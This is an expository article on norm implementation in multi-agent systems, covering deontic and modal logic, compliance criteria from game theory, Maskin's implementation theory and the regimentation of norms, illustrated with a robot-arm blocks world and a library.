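# Norm implementation: changing a system so that its agents comply with a norm

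## Models of agents, actions and norms

Norm implementation means changing a system so that its agents comply with a norm. An agent is anything that chooses its own actions, such as a person, a company, a program or a robot. A norm is a standard for those actions, for example the rule that readers return library books within three weeks. Writing the rule down defines what counts as a violation but doesn't ensure that readers comply. In 2009, Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre formulated the problem of securing compliance mathematically in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*. They treated each solution, from outright prevention to fines, as a defined change to a model of the system. The model uses ideas from computer science to represent actions, from game theory to represent choices, and from the logic of obligation to represent norms.

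The systems in question are normative multi-agent systems. A multi-agent system contains several agents that make their own decisions and act in a shared environment. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, call such a system normative when it represents norms explicitly, lets agents decide whether to follow them, and specifies how far agents may modify them. A workshop in 2007 agreed on a second definition, which also allows for disobedience and lists the mechanisms a system needs to create, communicate, change and enforce norms and to detect violations.

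A developer who writes all the agents in a system can build the desired behaviour into them. This is not possible in open systems, which agents may join and leave at will. On the internet, different vendors design the agents, as Rodrigo Agerri noted in a seminar abstract in *Normative Multi-agent Systems* (Boella, Verhagen and van der Torre, 2007). *Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013) lists the conditions under which norms become useful: the agents' motives are beyond the system's control, some agents may be malicious or incompetent, and the agents represent different people with conflicting goals. Its example is commerce, where nobody can physically stop a seller from keeping the buyer's money and shipping nothing. The designer of an open system, meaning whoever sets its norms, can change its rules but not the inner workings of its agents.

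Some researchers have recently doubted that this approach carries over to language models. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that the field's definition assumes that agents have a designed cognitive mechanism, whereas researchers may not know a language model's mechanisms. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts the explicit logical rules of classic systems with the norms of language-model agents, which are mostly implicit or in ordinary language. The first objection has little force against Boella and colleagues, who state that their definition assumes nothing about an agent's internal workings. But it does apply to the models below, because they require the designer to know what each agent prefers.

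### States, arrows and formulas

A transition system is a set of states joined by labelled arrows, where each arrow represents an action that leads from one state to another or back to the same state. Each state is also labelled with the facts that hold there. For example, a lamp with a worn switch has two states, dark and lit. Pressing the switch in the dark usually lights the lamp, but sometimes the contact fails and the lamp stays dark. Two arrows labelled "press" therefore start at the dark state, one leading to the lit state and the other back to the dark state. Once the lamp is lit, the switch locks and cannot be pressed again, so no arrow starts at the lit state.

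Modal logic supplies a compact notation for what actions do. For an action *a* and a statement φ:

- [*a*]φ is true at a state if every *a*-arrow leaving that state leads to a state where φ is true;
- ⟨*a*⟩φ is true at a state if some *a*-arrow leaving it leads to a state where φ is true.

At the dark state, ⟨press⟩lit is true because one arrow reaches the lit state, and [press]lit is false because the other does not. The lit state has no press-arrow, so ⟨press⟩φ is false there for every φ, and [press]φ is true for every φ because no arrow can provide a counterexample. This convention makes it possible to express whether an agent can perform an action. If ⊤ is a statement that is always true and ⊥ is one that is always false, ⟨*a*⟩⊤ means that the agent can perform *a*, and [*a*]⊥ means that it cannot.

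Grossi and colleagues work with deterministic actions, which have at most one result in any given state, so ⟨*a*⟩φ → [*a*]φ holds. The worn switch breaks this condition, which a good switch would satisfy. When actions are deterministic, ⟨*a*⟩φ and [*a*]φ differ only in states where *a* is unavailable. A full model is a structure *m* = ⟨*W*, *W*end, {*R*a}, *I*⟩, where *W* is the set of states, *W*end is the set of final states, *R*a is the set of pairs of states that an *a*-arrow connects, and *I* is the function that maps each label to the states that carry it.

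### Trees as games

A transition system is a finite tree if it has finitely many states and a starting state from which exactly one path leads to each of the others. It becomes a game in extensive form when each non-final state is labelled with the agent whose turn it is to move, and each final state with a payoff for each agent, a number that is higher for outcomes the agent likes better. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, define such a game by its players, its possible histories (sequences of actions), a function that assigns a player to each unfinished history, and the players' preferences over the finished ones. The two descriptions correspond because each state in a tree has exactly one history leading to it. Osborne and Rubinstein also assume that a player who moves knows every earlier action.

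The correspondence lets modal formulas describe which strategies players have. *Extensive Games as Process Models* (van Benthem 2001) gives a game in which player A chooses *a* or *b* and player E then chooses *c* or *d*. The formula [*a*∪*b*]⟨*c*∪*d*⟩*p*, where ∪ stands for a choice between actions, is true at the start if E has a reply leading to *p* whatever A does, which means that E has a strategy that guarantees *p*.

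Osborne and Rubinstein introduce the equilibrium concepts with a small game about entering a market. A competitor moves first and chooses In or Out. If it chooses Out, the game ends with a payoff of 1 for the competitor and 5 for the incumbent firm. If it chooses In, the incumbent chooses between Fight, a price war that gives both firms 0, and Cooperate, which gives both 2.

A strategy specifies an action for every point at which the player might have to move, including points the play never reaches. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. The entry game has two equilibria. In the first, the competitor enters and the incumbent cooperates. In the second, the competitor stays out and the incumbent plans to fight any entry. The second is an equilibrium because the competitor would get 0 instead of 1 by entering,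 and the incumbent loses nothing by planning to fight, since it never has to carry out the plan.

That plan is not credible, because if the competitor did enter, the incumbent would get 2 by cooperating and 0 by fighting. Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such plans because it requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point of the game, including points not reached. Let *z*(*h*, *s*) be the end of the game when play starts from history *h* and follows the strategies *s*. The strategies *s* are subgame-perfect if, after every history *h* at which a player moves, that player likes *z*(*h*, *s*) at least as well as any ending it could reach from *h* by changing only its own strategy. A Nash equilibrium has to pass this test only at the start of the game. In the entry game, only the pair In and Cooperate is subgame-perfect, which can be found by working backwards from the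 incumbent's choice to the competitor's. The same question of credibility arises for norms when compliance depends on a threat of punishment, because the punisher may have no reason to punish after the violation has happened.

Actual behaviour can depart from equilibrium. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue, and continuing costs the mover $1 and gives the other player $2. The first player stops immediately in every Nash equilibrium, yet people in experiments tend to continue for a while. Osborne and Rubinstein suggest that many are embarrassed to take $1 at a cost of $2 to someone else, and that some are unsure how the other player reasons. A designer can therefore rely on equilibrium only if the payoffs capture what the agents care about and the agents reason as the theory assumes.

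### Norms as labels on states

The remaining ingredient comes from deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. In 1958 the logician Alan Ross Anderson proposed to define obligation with the help of one extra symbol, here *s*, for a bad state of affairs: a violation, or liability to a sanction. A statement *p* is obligatory if its failure necessarily brings the bad state with it. Kanger reached a mirror image of this idea independently, using a symbol *d* for a situation that meets all normative demands. With □ for "necessarily" and O for "it is obligatory that", the two definitions are

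O*p* = □(¬*p* → *s*)  (Anderson)

O*p* = □(*d* → *p*)  (Kanger)

and they coincide when *s* is the negation of *d*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* raises a doubt about Kanger's version as an account of what obligation *is*, since the notion of a normative demand already seems to contain the notion of obligation. The formal usefulness of the definition does not depend on the answer. A designer in any case decides which states count as violations, and so needs no deeper analysis of the symbol.

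Anderson's definition applies to statements, though writers in this tradition often illustrated it with actions. John-Jules Meyer separated actions from statements in 1988. He recounts in *Deontic Dynamic Logic* that the new idea was to call an action α forbidden if and only if performing it leads to a violation, written Fα = [α]*V*, where *V* is the violation. An action is permitted if it is not forbidden, which amounts to ⟨α⟩¬*V*. Meyer found obligation harder to define, because an obligation to do α is a prohibition on not doing α, and it is far from obvious what action "not doing α" should be. The prohibitions in the example below avoid this difficulty.

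Under Meyer's definition, an impossible action counts as forbidden, because [α]*V* is true wherever α has no arrow. *Alternative Reductions for Dynamic Deontic Logics* considers the other obvious definition, on which an action is forbidden if at least one way of performing it leads to a violation, and finds that both definitions have implausible consequences. When actions are deterministic, the two definitions differ only on actions that the agent cannot perform. Another problem is that Meyer's definition depends only on the state at the end of an action. Ron van der Meyden pointed out that killing the president and then opening a door is therefore permitted if opening the door is permitted after the killing. In a tree, each state has a single history, so a designer can fix this by hand, keeping the violation label on every state that follows the offence.

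Grossi and colleagues adopt this approach and add a condition. They express the content of a norm in the form

*pre* → [*a*]*viol*

which means that in every state where the condition *pre* holds, action *a* leads to a state with the label *viol*. For a norm addressed to a particular agent *i* the label is *viol*(*i*), the mark on a state that *i* has brought about against the norm. The formula is a labelling constraint: it restricts where the labels in a transition system may go. A set of such formulas picks out all the transition systems that satisfy them, and this set of systems represents the content of the norms.

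A labelling constraint describes violations but does not prevent them, and it leaves every arrow and payoff unchanged. The separation of describing from preventing is deliberate. Boella and colleagues quote a 1993 complaint by Meyer and Wieringa that computer scientists mostly had no way to specify behaviour that is illegal "but nevertheless possible", and often ruled it out, although a specification should cover what happens when it occurs. *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems* (Jones and Sergot, 1995) uses the library regulations of Imperial College to make a related point, that deontic logic becomes necessary once one has to distinguish explicitly between what ought to be the case and what is. A constraint also leaves open what the designer does next. A system without the forbidden arrow also satisfies the constraint, for the same reason that [press]φ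 was true of the locked switch.

In the model, once a state is labelled a violation, any later rule can refer to that fact, but in an open system someone has to notice the violation first. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes detecting violations under limited observability as a persistent technical bottleneck.

### The robot arm

Grossi and colleagues illustrate this with the blocks world, a toy environment that artificial intelligence researchers have long used to study planning. Blocks *a* and *c* stand on the floor, called *d*, and block *b* sits on *a*. A robot arm, agent *i*, moves the blocks. The action move(*b*, *a*, *c*) takes *b* off *a* and puts it on *c*. In the usual version, the arm can move a block only if it is clear, meaning nothing lies on it. At the start the arm could therefore move *b* onto *c* but could not move *a*.

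The variant drops this restriction for the action move(*a*, *d*, *c*), which takes *a* from the floor and puts it on *c*. The arm can now perform it while *b* is still on *a*, and then it moves the whole stack at once. The designer objects to this. Leaving out the physical effects of the move, the norm is

on(*a*, *d*) ∧ clear(*c*) ∧ ¬clear(*a*) ∧ turn(*i*) → [move(*a*, *d*, *c*)(*i*)]*viol*(*i*)

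If *a* is on the floor, *c* is clear, *a* is not clear and it is the arm's turn, then moving *a* onto *c* leads to a state in which the arm has committed a violation. The formula has the form *pre* → [*a*]*viol*, where *pre* is the conjunction of these four facts. Moving *a* after the arm has cleared it is not a violation.

The starting model is a tree with three states. Grossi and colleagues write "+" for the allowed action move(*b*, *a*, *c*) and "−" for the forbidden action move(*a*, *d*, *c*).

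| State | How the arm gets there | Payoff to the arm | Violation label |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | starting state, the arm's turn | none yet | none |
| w2 | "+" from w1 | 0 | none |
| w3 | "−" from w1 | 1 | *viol*(*i*) |

The model's tree is the same whether the designer phrased the norm as an obligation to do "+", a prohibition on "−", an obligation to reach w2 or a prohibition on reaching w3. The example stipulates payoffs that favour the arm's forbidden move.

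The equilibrium is easy to find because there is only one player with one choice. The arm gets 1 from "−" and 0 from "+", and the label on w3 does not reduce the payoff from "−". An arm that maximises its payoff therefore moves the whole stack, even though the model satisfies the designer's constraint.

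## Specifying a norm and implementing it are different problems

The constraint alone does not stop the robot arm, so the designer must also change the system to make the arm comply. Grossi and colleagues call this the norm implementation problem, which they define as how to make the agents in a system comply with a given set of norms.

Their example is a library whose readers must return books within a fixed period. This rule is the specification, and whatever the library does to get the books back on time is the implementation. The library might fine readers who return books late, refuse to lend them anything else, or reward readers who return them on time. It cannot make late return impossible, because only the reader can bring back a book that has left the building.

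*Ruling the Blocks World* (Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre 2009), a companion version of the same work, divides norm creation into creating the obligation, which other researchers call norm design, and creating the sanction that goes with it, which is one example of norm implementation. Implementation also differs from checking compliance, which means deciding whether an existing organisation meets the rules. Grossi and colleagues give the examples of a hospital under medical regulations and a bank under the Basel 2 rules. Their example of implementation is designing an auction in which the bidders cannot cooperate with one another.

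The auction raises the question of what a norm is, since "bidders cannot cooperate" looks much like any other software requirement. Grossi and colleagues warn that calling every requirement a norm makes the concept "empty and useless". One safeguard is to speak of norms only when the running system represents them explicitly, which they call the strong interpretation. The implementation problem belongs to a weak interpretation, under which norms need to be explicit only in the system's specification. This is reasonable because a designer can implement a norm by removing the forbidden action, and the running system then doesn't need to represent the norm. But something else must then distinguish norms from other requirements. In the robot example, it is the possibility of violation, because the starting tree contains an arrow that the agent can choose and that leads to a state with a violation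 label. A requirement that the arm can lift ten kilograms is different, since an arm with too weak a motor fails to meet it without making a choice.

### What the designer has to write down

In a game-theoretic treatment, according to Grossi and colleagues, the designer has to represent four things:

- the game without the implemented norm;
- the game with the implemented norm;
- the procedure for getting from one to the other;
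- the compliance criterion, which states when the norm counts as fulfilled.

For the robot arm, the game without the implemented norm is the tree with three states. The designer has specified the norm, so w3 already carries the label *viol*(*i*), but nothing has been changed that would affect what the arm does. For the library, in the game without the implemented norm, each reader chooses between returning the book on time and keeping it. In the game with the implemented norm, keeping the book might lead to a fine. The procedure is "attach this fine to every late return", and the criterion might be that no reader does better by keeping the book.

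A procedure such as "delete every arrow that breaks the norm" applies to any tree, whereas a pair of games showing what has changed describes only a single case. Grossi and colleagues criticise Boella and van der Torre's earlier game-theoretic account of norm creation for giving no procedure that leads from a norm to a system in which it is implemented. They also object that the account represents games as tables of strategies, which leave out the order of moves. A tree shows that order, so it can distinguish implementation methods that differ only in timing, such as blocking an action beforehand and undoing it afterwards.

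The arm's starting tree already satisfies the specification, so implementing the norm also requires meeting the compliance criterion. Grossi and colleagues describe implementation as selecting, from the transition systems that satisfy the specification, those in which agents either cannot reach the violation states or have no incentive to do so.

### Three tests of compliance

That description contains two criteria: violation is impossible, or it is irrational in the sense of game theory. A third, weaker criterion asks only that compliance be an equilibrium. A little notation makes all of them exact. Call a path from the starting state to a final state a play. For the game with the implemented norm, let

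- *P* be the set of all plays;
- *E* be the set of plays that result when the agents follow some equilibrium;
- *C* be the set of plays that pass through no state with a violation label.

The criteria, from strongest to weakest, are then

*P* ⊆ *C*  (no play reaches a violation)

*E* ⊆ *C*  (no rational agent chooses a violation)

*E* ∩ *C* ≠ ∅  (compliance is an equilibrium)

Every equilibrium play is a play, so a game that satisfies *P* ⊆ *C* also satisfies *E* ⊆ *C*. If *E* ⊆ *C* holds, then *E* ∩ *C* contains at least one play, provided the game has an equilibrium. Every finite tree in which the players know all earlier moves has one.

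The robot arm shows that the criteria really differ. Keep the payoff of the forbidden move "−" at 1 and vary the rest of the tree:

| Tree | What a rational arm may do | *P* ⊆ *C* | *E* ⊆ *C* | *E* ∩ *C* ≠ ∅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "+" pays 0, as at the start | "−" | no | no | no |
| "+" pays 1 | either move | no | no | yes |
| "+" pays 2 | "+" | no | yes | yes |
| the arrow "−" is gone | "+" | yes | yes | yes |

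When both moves have a payoff of 1, the arm has no reason to keep or break the norm, so compliance and violation are both equilibria. This would rarely satisfy a designer when there is a single agent, but it can be enough when there are several. Two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. A norm to keep left satisfies only the weakest criterion, but announcing it may be all the drivers need to settle on the same side.

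The result also depends on which kind of equilibrium the designer uses. In the entry game from the previous section, suppose that a norm forbids the competitor to enter the market. Of the game's two Nash equilibria, only the one in which the competitor stays out complies, so the game satisfies *E* ∩ *C* ≠ ∅ but not *E* ⊆ *C*. If the designer counts only subgame-perfect equilibria, the only remaining outcome is entry, and the game fails every test. The compliant Nash equilibrium rests on a threat that the incumbent would never carry out, so a designer who relied on Nash equilibrium would wrongly conclude that the norm could hold.

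Grossi and colleagues use Nash equilibrium in an example with an added enforcer, but note that a designer could choose another equilibrium concept. In the example, the only equilibrium is for both agents to comply, so *E* ⊆ *C* holds with a single play in *E*. They also concede that an agent may sometimes ignore an incentive and violate the norm. *E* ⊆ *C* therefore predicts compliance by rational agents, but only *P* ⊆ *C* rules out violations by all agents.

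### Implementation theory in economics

Grossi and colleagues take the word "implementation" from economics, where it refers to a branch of game theory that designs the rules of an interaction so that self-interested people reach outcomes that are good for society. They cite the economists Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Matthew Jackson, including Jackson's survey *A crash course in implementation theory* (Jackson 2001).

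In his prize lecture *Mechanism Design*, Maskin (2007) traces the modern theory to a dispute in the 1930s over whether central planning could do as well as free markets. Hurwicz found the dispute frustrating because the participants left terms such as "decentralization" undefined. In papers of 1960 and 1972, he defined such terms and introduced the idea of incentive compatibility. The people who hold the information a planner needs have their own aims, so a workable scheme must make it in their interest to act in ways that reveal what they know.

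Maskin explains the problem with two energy consumers, Alice and Bob. An authority has to choose one source of energy for both of them. There are two possible states of the world. In state 1 both care mostly about the present, and in state 2 they give much more weight to the future. They rank the sources as follows, best first:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
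| Alice in state 1 | gas | oil | coal | nuclear |
| Alice in state 2 | nuclear | gas | coal | oil |
| Bob in state 1 | nuclear | oil | coal | gas |
| Bob in state 2 | oil | gas | coal | nuclear |

The authority wants a source that Alice and Bob each rank first or second, which means oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. Alice and Bob know the state, but the authority does not. Suppose it asks them which state they are in, follows their answers if they agree, and tosses a coin between oil and gas if they disagree. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always reports state 2. Bob prefers oil to gas in both states, so he always reports state 1. The authority therefore always tosses the coin and has a 50% chance of choosing the right source.

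A less obvious scheme succeeds. Alice chooses Top or Bottom, Bob chooses Left or Right at the same time, and the authority supplies the source in the matching cell:

| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: Top | oil | coal |
| Alice: Bottom | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Left is better for Bob whatever Alice does, since he prefers oil to coal and nuclear power to gas. Bob therefore plays Left, and Alice plays Top because she prefers oil to nuclear power, so the outcome is oil. In state 2, Bottom is better for Alice whatever Bob does. Bob then plays Right because he prefers gas to nuclear power, so the outcome is gas. Each state has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and it produces the source the authority wanted, even though the authority does not know the state when it sets up the scheme.

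In the general definition, a social choice rule *f* assigns to each state θ the set *f*(θ) of outcomes that are best in that state. A mechanism *g* assigns an outcome to every combination of strategies. Corchón describes it as a list of the messages that people may send together with a function from messages to outcomes. If NE*g*(θ) is the set of outcomes that the Nash equilibria of *g* produce in state θ, then *g* implements *f* in Nash equilibrium when

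NE*g*(θ) = *f*(θ) for every state θ.

Some versions are stricter about what counts as an equilibrium. *Implementation in Mixed Nash Equilibrium* (Mezzetti and Renou, 2009) includes equilibria in which players choose their strategies at random.

Norm implementation differs from this definition in several ways. One is that the economist requires both that every equilibrium be optimal and that every optimal outcome be an equilibrium. The criterion *E* ⊆ *C* corresponds only to the first requirement. The library wants no rational reader to be late, but it does not need an equilibrium for each permitted day of return.

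The two problems also differ in who carries out the result. Maskin remarks that if a government already knew which public goods were best, the design problem would be trivial, because it could pass a law requiring that choice. Grossi and colleagues start from that point, with a designer who already knows which behaviour is wanted and has made the rule, but whose agents may break it. A law is enough in Maskin's case because the government itself provides the goods. Alice and Bob only send messages, and the authority then delivers the oil or gas, whereas the robot arm moves the blocks itself.

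The most important difference is what the designer knows. An economic mechanism has to work for every set of preferences that people might have. In the models of Grossi and colleagues, the payoffs are written into the tree, so the transformation only has to work for those payoffs. Raising the payoff of "+" to 2 is enough to stop an arm that gets 1 from the forbidden move, but an arm that gets 3 from it would still move the stack. In an open system, where strangers write the agents, the designer is in the position of the energy authority. Only the criterion *P* ⊆ *C* avoids this difficulty, because a tree that satisfies it does so whatever the agents' payoffs are.

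Maskin also proved that an authority that does not know the agents' preferences cannot achieve some goals. In a variant of the energy example, Alice ranks gas first and oil second in both states, and Bob ranks nuclear power first, oil second, coal third and gas last in both. The states differ only in Alice's lower ranks: she puts coal above nuclear power in state 1 and nuclear power above coal in state 2. The authority wants oil in state 1 and nuclear power in state 2. Any mechanism that achieves this needs a pair of strategies that leads to oil and is an equilibrium in state 1. This pair is also an equilibrium in state 2. Bob's preferences are the same in both states. Alice prefers only gas to oil, and she cannot get gas by switching strategies, since otherwise the pair would not be an equilibrium in state 1. The mechanism therefore allows oil in state 2, where the authority does not want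 it.

Maskin proved that a mechanism can implement a social choice rule in Nash equilibrium only if the rule is monotonic. This means that an outcome that is optimal in one state must also be optimal in any other state where it has not fallen in anyone's ranking relative to any alternative. The restriction does not apply when the designer knows the state and can set up a different game for each one, as Grossi and colleagues in effect assume. Without that assumption, they would have to ask which norms a designer can implement without knowing the agents' preferences.

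### Programs, restricted models and interpretation

In computer science, implementing something usually means programming it, and researchers also use "implementing norms" in this sense. Garcia-Camino, Noriega and Rodríguez-Aguilar (2005), in *Implementing Norms in Electronic Institutions*, worked on platforms where agents interact only by exchanging messages under set protocols. They designed a language for obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and translated its statements into rules that an expert-system program called Jess can run. In their auction example, a buyer who wins an item and has enough credit must pay before the payment session closes. Another rule takes ten units of credit from an agent that fails to announce a delivery by a certain date. While the auction runs, the program tracks which obligations, permissions and prohibitions are in force.

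Grossi and colleagues cite this work as an example of the sense of "implementation" that they do not mean. A norm can be implemented in this sense without being implemented in theirs. The program deducts the ten units correctly even if the loss is too small to make agents announce their deliveries. Garcia-Camino and colleagues say they are not concerned with how an agent decides which norms to obey, but that decision is the whole subject of norm implementation in the game-theoretic sense.

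The programming work does deal with how violations are detected, whereas a designer who attaches a fine to every violation in a game tree assumes that detection always succeeds. Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum, in *Norms in Multiagent Systems*, divide enforcement into detecting when a norm applies, detecting a violation and dealing with it. They show that norms differ greatly in how easily a platform can check them. A platform can look up at any moment whether a user has the access rights needed to appoint someone, but checking whether a buyer made at least one bid before leaving an auction house takes a long search through the logs, unless the platform keeps a separate list for each buyer. When a check takes too many resources to run all the time, they suggest running it at night or at random, like the security checks on airline passengers. If a norm obliges an administrator to correct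 false entries in a police register, a person with other sources of information has to judge which entries are false.

Research on social laws, which restrict agents' actions, uses "implementation" in another sense. Van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge (2007) use the word for a model, whereas Grossi and colleagues use it for the process of changing one. *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) restates the 2007 definition, which applies to concurrent game models. These are transition systems in which all agents act at once and their joint action determines the next state. A behavioural constraint η lists, for each agent and action, the states in which the agent may not perform that action. The implementation of η in a model *G*, written *G*†η, is the model left after deleting every transition that includes a prohibited action. A social law consists of a behavioural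 constraint η and a goal φ, and it is effective if φ always holds in *G*†η whatever the agents do.

Galimullin and colleagues give an example in which two robots carry an oxygen tank between a salon, a balcony and a patient's room. The tank must not pass through the warm balcony before it reaches the patient. Once both robots can move right, the designer can guarantee this by removing one robot's "left" action everywhere outside the patient's room.

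The model *G*†η can be read in two ways. The designer may have disabled the action, so that the robot cannot go left, or may be assuming that the robot obeys an instruction not to go left. The deleted transitions are the same in both cases. On the first reading, *G*†η is the result of implementing the norm, but on the second it only shows what would follow if somebody had solved the implementation problem. Grossi and colleagues make this objection to earlier work on social laws by Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz, which examines what follows when agents obey a law but does not discuss how to make them obey it.

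The definition of social laws requires a behavioural constraint to leave every agent at least one action in every state, a condition known as reasonableness. The three compliance criteria lack this condition. Without it, a designer could delete both of the robot arm's moves. The arm would do nothing, and the tree would satisfy *P* ⊆ *C*.

Finally, someone has to decide what the words of a norm cover. Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum (2006), in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, treat this as one of two parts of norm implementation, along with enforcement. An institution may require its members to handle personal data by a certain procedure, but the rule has no effect until the institution decides what counts as personal data. Similarly, the library has to decide whether a book dropped into the night box after closing time on the last day counts as returned on time.

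In the terminology of the 2009 paper, this decision belongs to the specification, because it determines which states carry the violation label. The disagreement is partly about words, but the boundary between specification and implementation is also hard to draw in practice. *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, by Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues, shows this by translating abstract norms into conditions on messages. One norm obliges a buyer who has won an item to pay the seller. In the translation, the buyer sends a payment message to an agent in the role of "payee", in the part of the platform reserved for payments. Programming the norm this way meant interpreting it, by deciding that such a message counts as paying the seller.

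### Whether implementation can be studied on its own

Grossi and colleagues assume that norm implementation can be studied separately from norm design. They acknowledge that many people disagree, on the grounds that a designer choosing between norms has to consider implementation at the same time. A norm that nobody can implement will not change behaviour, and it may do damage, because people who see others ignore one rule lose faith in the rest. Grossi and colleagues think this applies to legal systems in particular. If a library announced a two-week loan limit and never did anything about late books, readers might take its other rules less seriously.

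In a brief reply, Grossi and colleagues agree that the choice among norms has to take the available implementations into account, but deny that this is a reason against studying implementation separately. The reply is sound, and more can be said for it than they say. Let *v*(*N*, τ) measure how well a system works when the designer chooses the norms *N* and the transformation τ. To find the best pair, the designer must know, for each candidate *N*, which transformations would secure compliance and with what drawbacks, and that is the implementation problem with *N* held fixed. The objection therefore shows that norm design depends on the results of implementation, but not that one needs a theory of norm design before asking how to implement a given norm.

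Grossi and colleagues also give positive reasons for the separation. One is that engineers ordinarily divide a problem into parts. They compare this with the design of organisations, where one can define a role without knowing who will fill it. Similarly, a designer can first specify the states the system should avoid and then work out how to avoid them. If one method fails, the designer can try another without changing the norms. A library that finds its fines too small can suspend late readers instead and keep its three-week rule.

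Another reason is that in some systems the agents make norms themselves while the system is running. The designer of such a system cannot list its violation states in advance, but can still decide how the system will treat whatever norms the agents adopt. For instance, the operator of an online marketplace might let sellers vote on rules of trade and require a deposit from each seller, to be used to penalize anyone who breaks an approved rule.

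The chess example in Grossi and colleagues' 2006 paper has three versions. In the first, a chess program accepts only legal moves, which implements the rules of chess completely. In the second, players can make any move and an automatic referee catches every illegal one, so a player can make an illegal move on purpose to distract the opponent or to signal something. In the third, a human referee may overlook violations, and players who are known to be honest gain their opponents' trust. The rules are identical in all three versions, but the players have different options and different reasons for using them. The example supports the idea that methods are interchangeable, in that the norm stays fixed when the designer replaces the method, but much else about the system may change. In the notation above, *v* depends on τ even among transformations that all secure compliance, so a designer cannot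 rank norms first and then pick any method that works.

Some of the isolation comes from simplifying assumptions. Grossi and colleagues assume that every agent knows each norm and its implementation as soon as they exist, and accepts that the norm exists even when the agent does not comply. This sets aside the problems of communicating norms and getting agents to recognise them. Both are real problems for the library, where some late readers will never have looked at the due date. Higher fines would have little effect on those readers and a reminder would have more, but a model in which everyone knows the rules cannot represent the difference.

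Implementing a norm can also lead to redesigning it. Grossi and colleagues mention that a system may detect frequent violations of a norm, infer that the norm is not working, and propose that the agents vote on retracting or changing it. The distinction is hardest to draw when a designer gets the desired behaviour by changing the norms and leaving the enforcement as it is, because changing the specification is then a means of implementation.

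Even when implementation is separated from design, it is not safe to implement norms one at a time. Grossi and colleagues point out that implementing a new norm may disrupt the implementation of others, though they leave this effect out of their analysis. Suppose the library starts to suspend readers who return books late, and it also has a rule against taking books out without registering the loan. A suspended reader who needs a book can no longer borrow it properly, and so has a stronger motive to take it without registering the loan.

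## Making violations impossible

The most direct way to implement a norm is to take away the means of breaking it. Grossi and colleagues call this regimentation, a term they borrow from Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot's work on law and computer systems. In their 2006 paper, Grossi and colleagues give the example of online shops, which deliver nothing until the customer has agreed to a credit card charge. Regimentation is meant to meet the strictest of the three compliance criteria, *P* ⊆ *C*, under which no play reaches a violation.

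### Deleting the forbidden arrows

To regiment a norm with the condition *pre*, the designer replaces *R*a, the set of pairs of states that an *a*-arrow connects, with

*R*a′ = *R*a − {(*w*, *w*′) : *pre* is true at *w* and *viol*(*i*) is true at *w*′}

The new set contains no *a*-arrows that start where the norm applies and end in a violation. The other arrows, and all labels and payoffs, stay the same.

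In the robot example, the norm applies at w1, so the designer deletes the pair (w1, w3), the "−" arrow by which the arm moves the whole stack. The arm can now only move *b*, for a payoff of 0, and can no longer reach the payoff of 1 at w3. The formula deletes only the arrow, but a tree must have a path from its starting state to every other state, so w3 must be removed too. Grossi and colleagues omit it from their diagram of the result.

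In the new model the following formula is true everywhere:

on(*a*, *d*) ∧ clear(*c*) ∧ ¬clear(*a*) ∧ turn(*i*) → [move(*a*, *d*, *c*)(*i*)]⊥

It means that the arm cannot move *a* onto *c* while something lies on *a*. From this, Grossi and colleagues derive a condition for when the arm can make the move, which they print as

on(*a*, *d*) ∧ clear(*c*) ∧ ¬clear(*a*) ∧ turn(*i*) ↔ ⟨move(*a*, *d*, *c*)(*i*)⟩⊤

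This must be a misprint. It would allow the move exactly when something lies on *a*, which is what the designer wanted to prevent. The two formulas have the same left-hand side, and together they imply that it is never true, yet it is true at w1. The correct form has no negation before clear(*a*):

on(*a*, *d*) ∧ clear(*c*) ∧ clear(*a*) ∧ turn(*i*) ↔ ⟨move(*a*, *d*, *c*)(*i*)⟩⊤

The arm could originally make the move whenever *a* was on the floor, *c* was clear and it was the arm's turn. The deletion removes only the arrows from those states where *a* is not clear, so the arm can still make the move if the three original conditions hold and *a* is clear.

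The corrected formula is also the usual rule of the blocks world. Grossi and colleagues point out that regimenting the norm in their variant produces the ordinary blocks world.

In this example, the deletion formula doesn't need to check where an arrow ends. If a norm has the form *pre* → [*a*]*viol*, every *a*-arrow from a state where *pre* is true ends in a violation. The check only makes a difference when an action can have several results and some of them are acceptable.

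### Dead ends

The formula deletes arrows even when this leaves a state with none. Suppose someone has glued *b* to *a*, so the arm can no longer lift *b* by itself and "−" is its only move. After the deletion, it is still the arm's turn at w1, but the arm has no move. Since w1 is not a final state and has no payoff, the model is no longer a game. A system that is supposed to run indefinitely would stop there.

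One remedy is to redirect the forbidden arrow instead of deleting it, replacing (*w*, *w*′) with (*w*, *w*) so that the action leads back to where it started. The arm can try to move the stack, but nothing happens. This always leaves the agent something to do, though it causes two formal problems. A model with a loop is not a tree, and since play may go on forever, one cannot find an equilibrium by working backwards from the end. A designer can avoid this by allowing a fixed number of attempts and giving each its own copy of the state. The loop also conflicts with the specification, because *pre* → [*a*]*viol* requires *a* to end in a violation state and *w* is not one. The solution is to distinguish an attempt, which has a loop, from the action itself, which has no arrow.

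The other remedy is to require reasonableness, as research on social laws does, and never remove an agent's last action. Galimullin and colleagues build this into their definition of removal. Let *d* be the set of actions available to an agent in some state and *U* the set that the designer wants to remove there. The agent's new set of actions is

*d* − *U*, if this leaves at least one action, and otherwise *d*.

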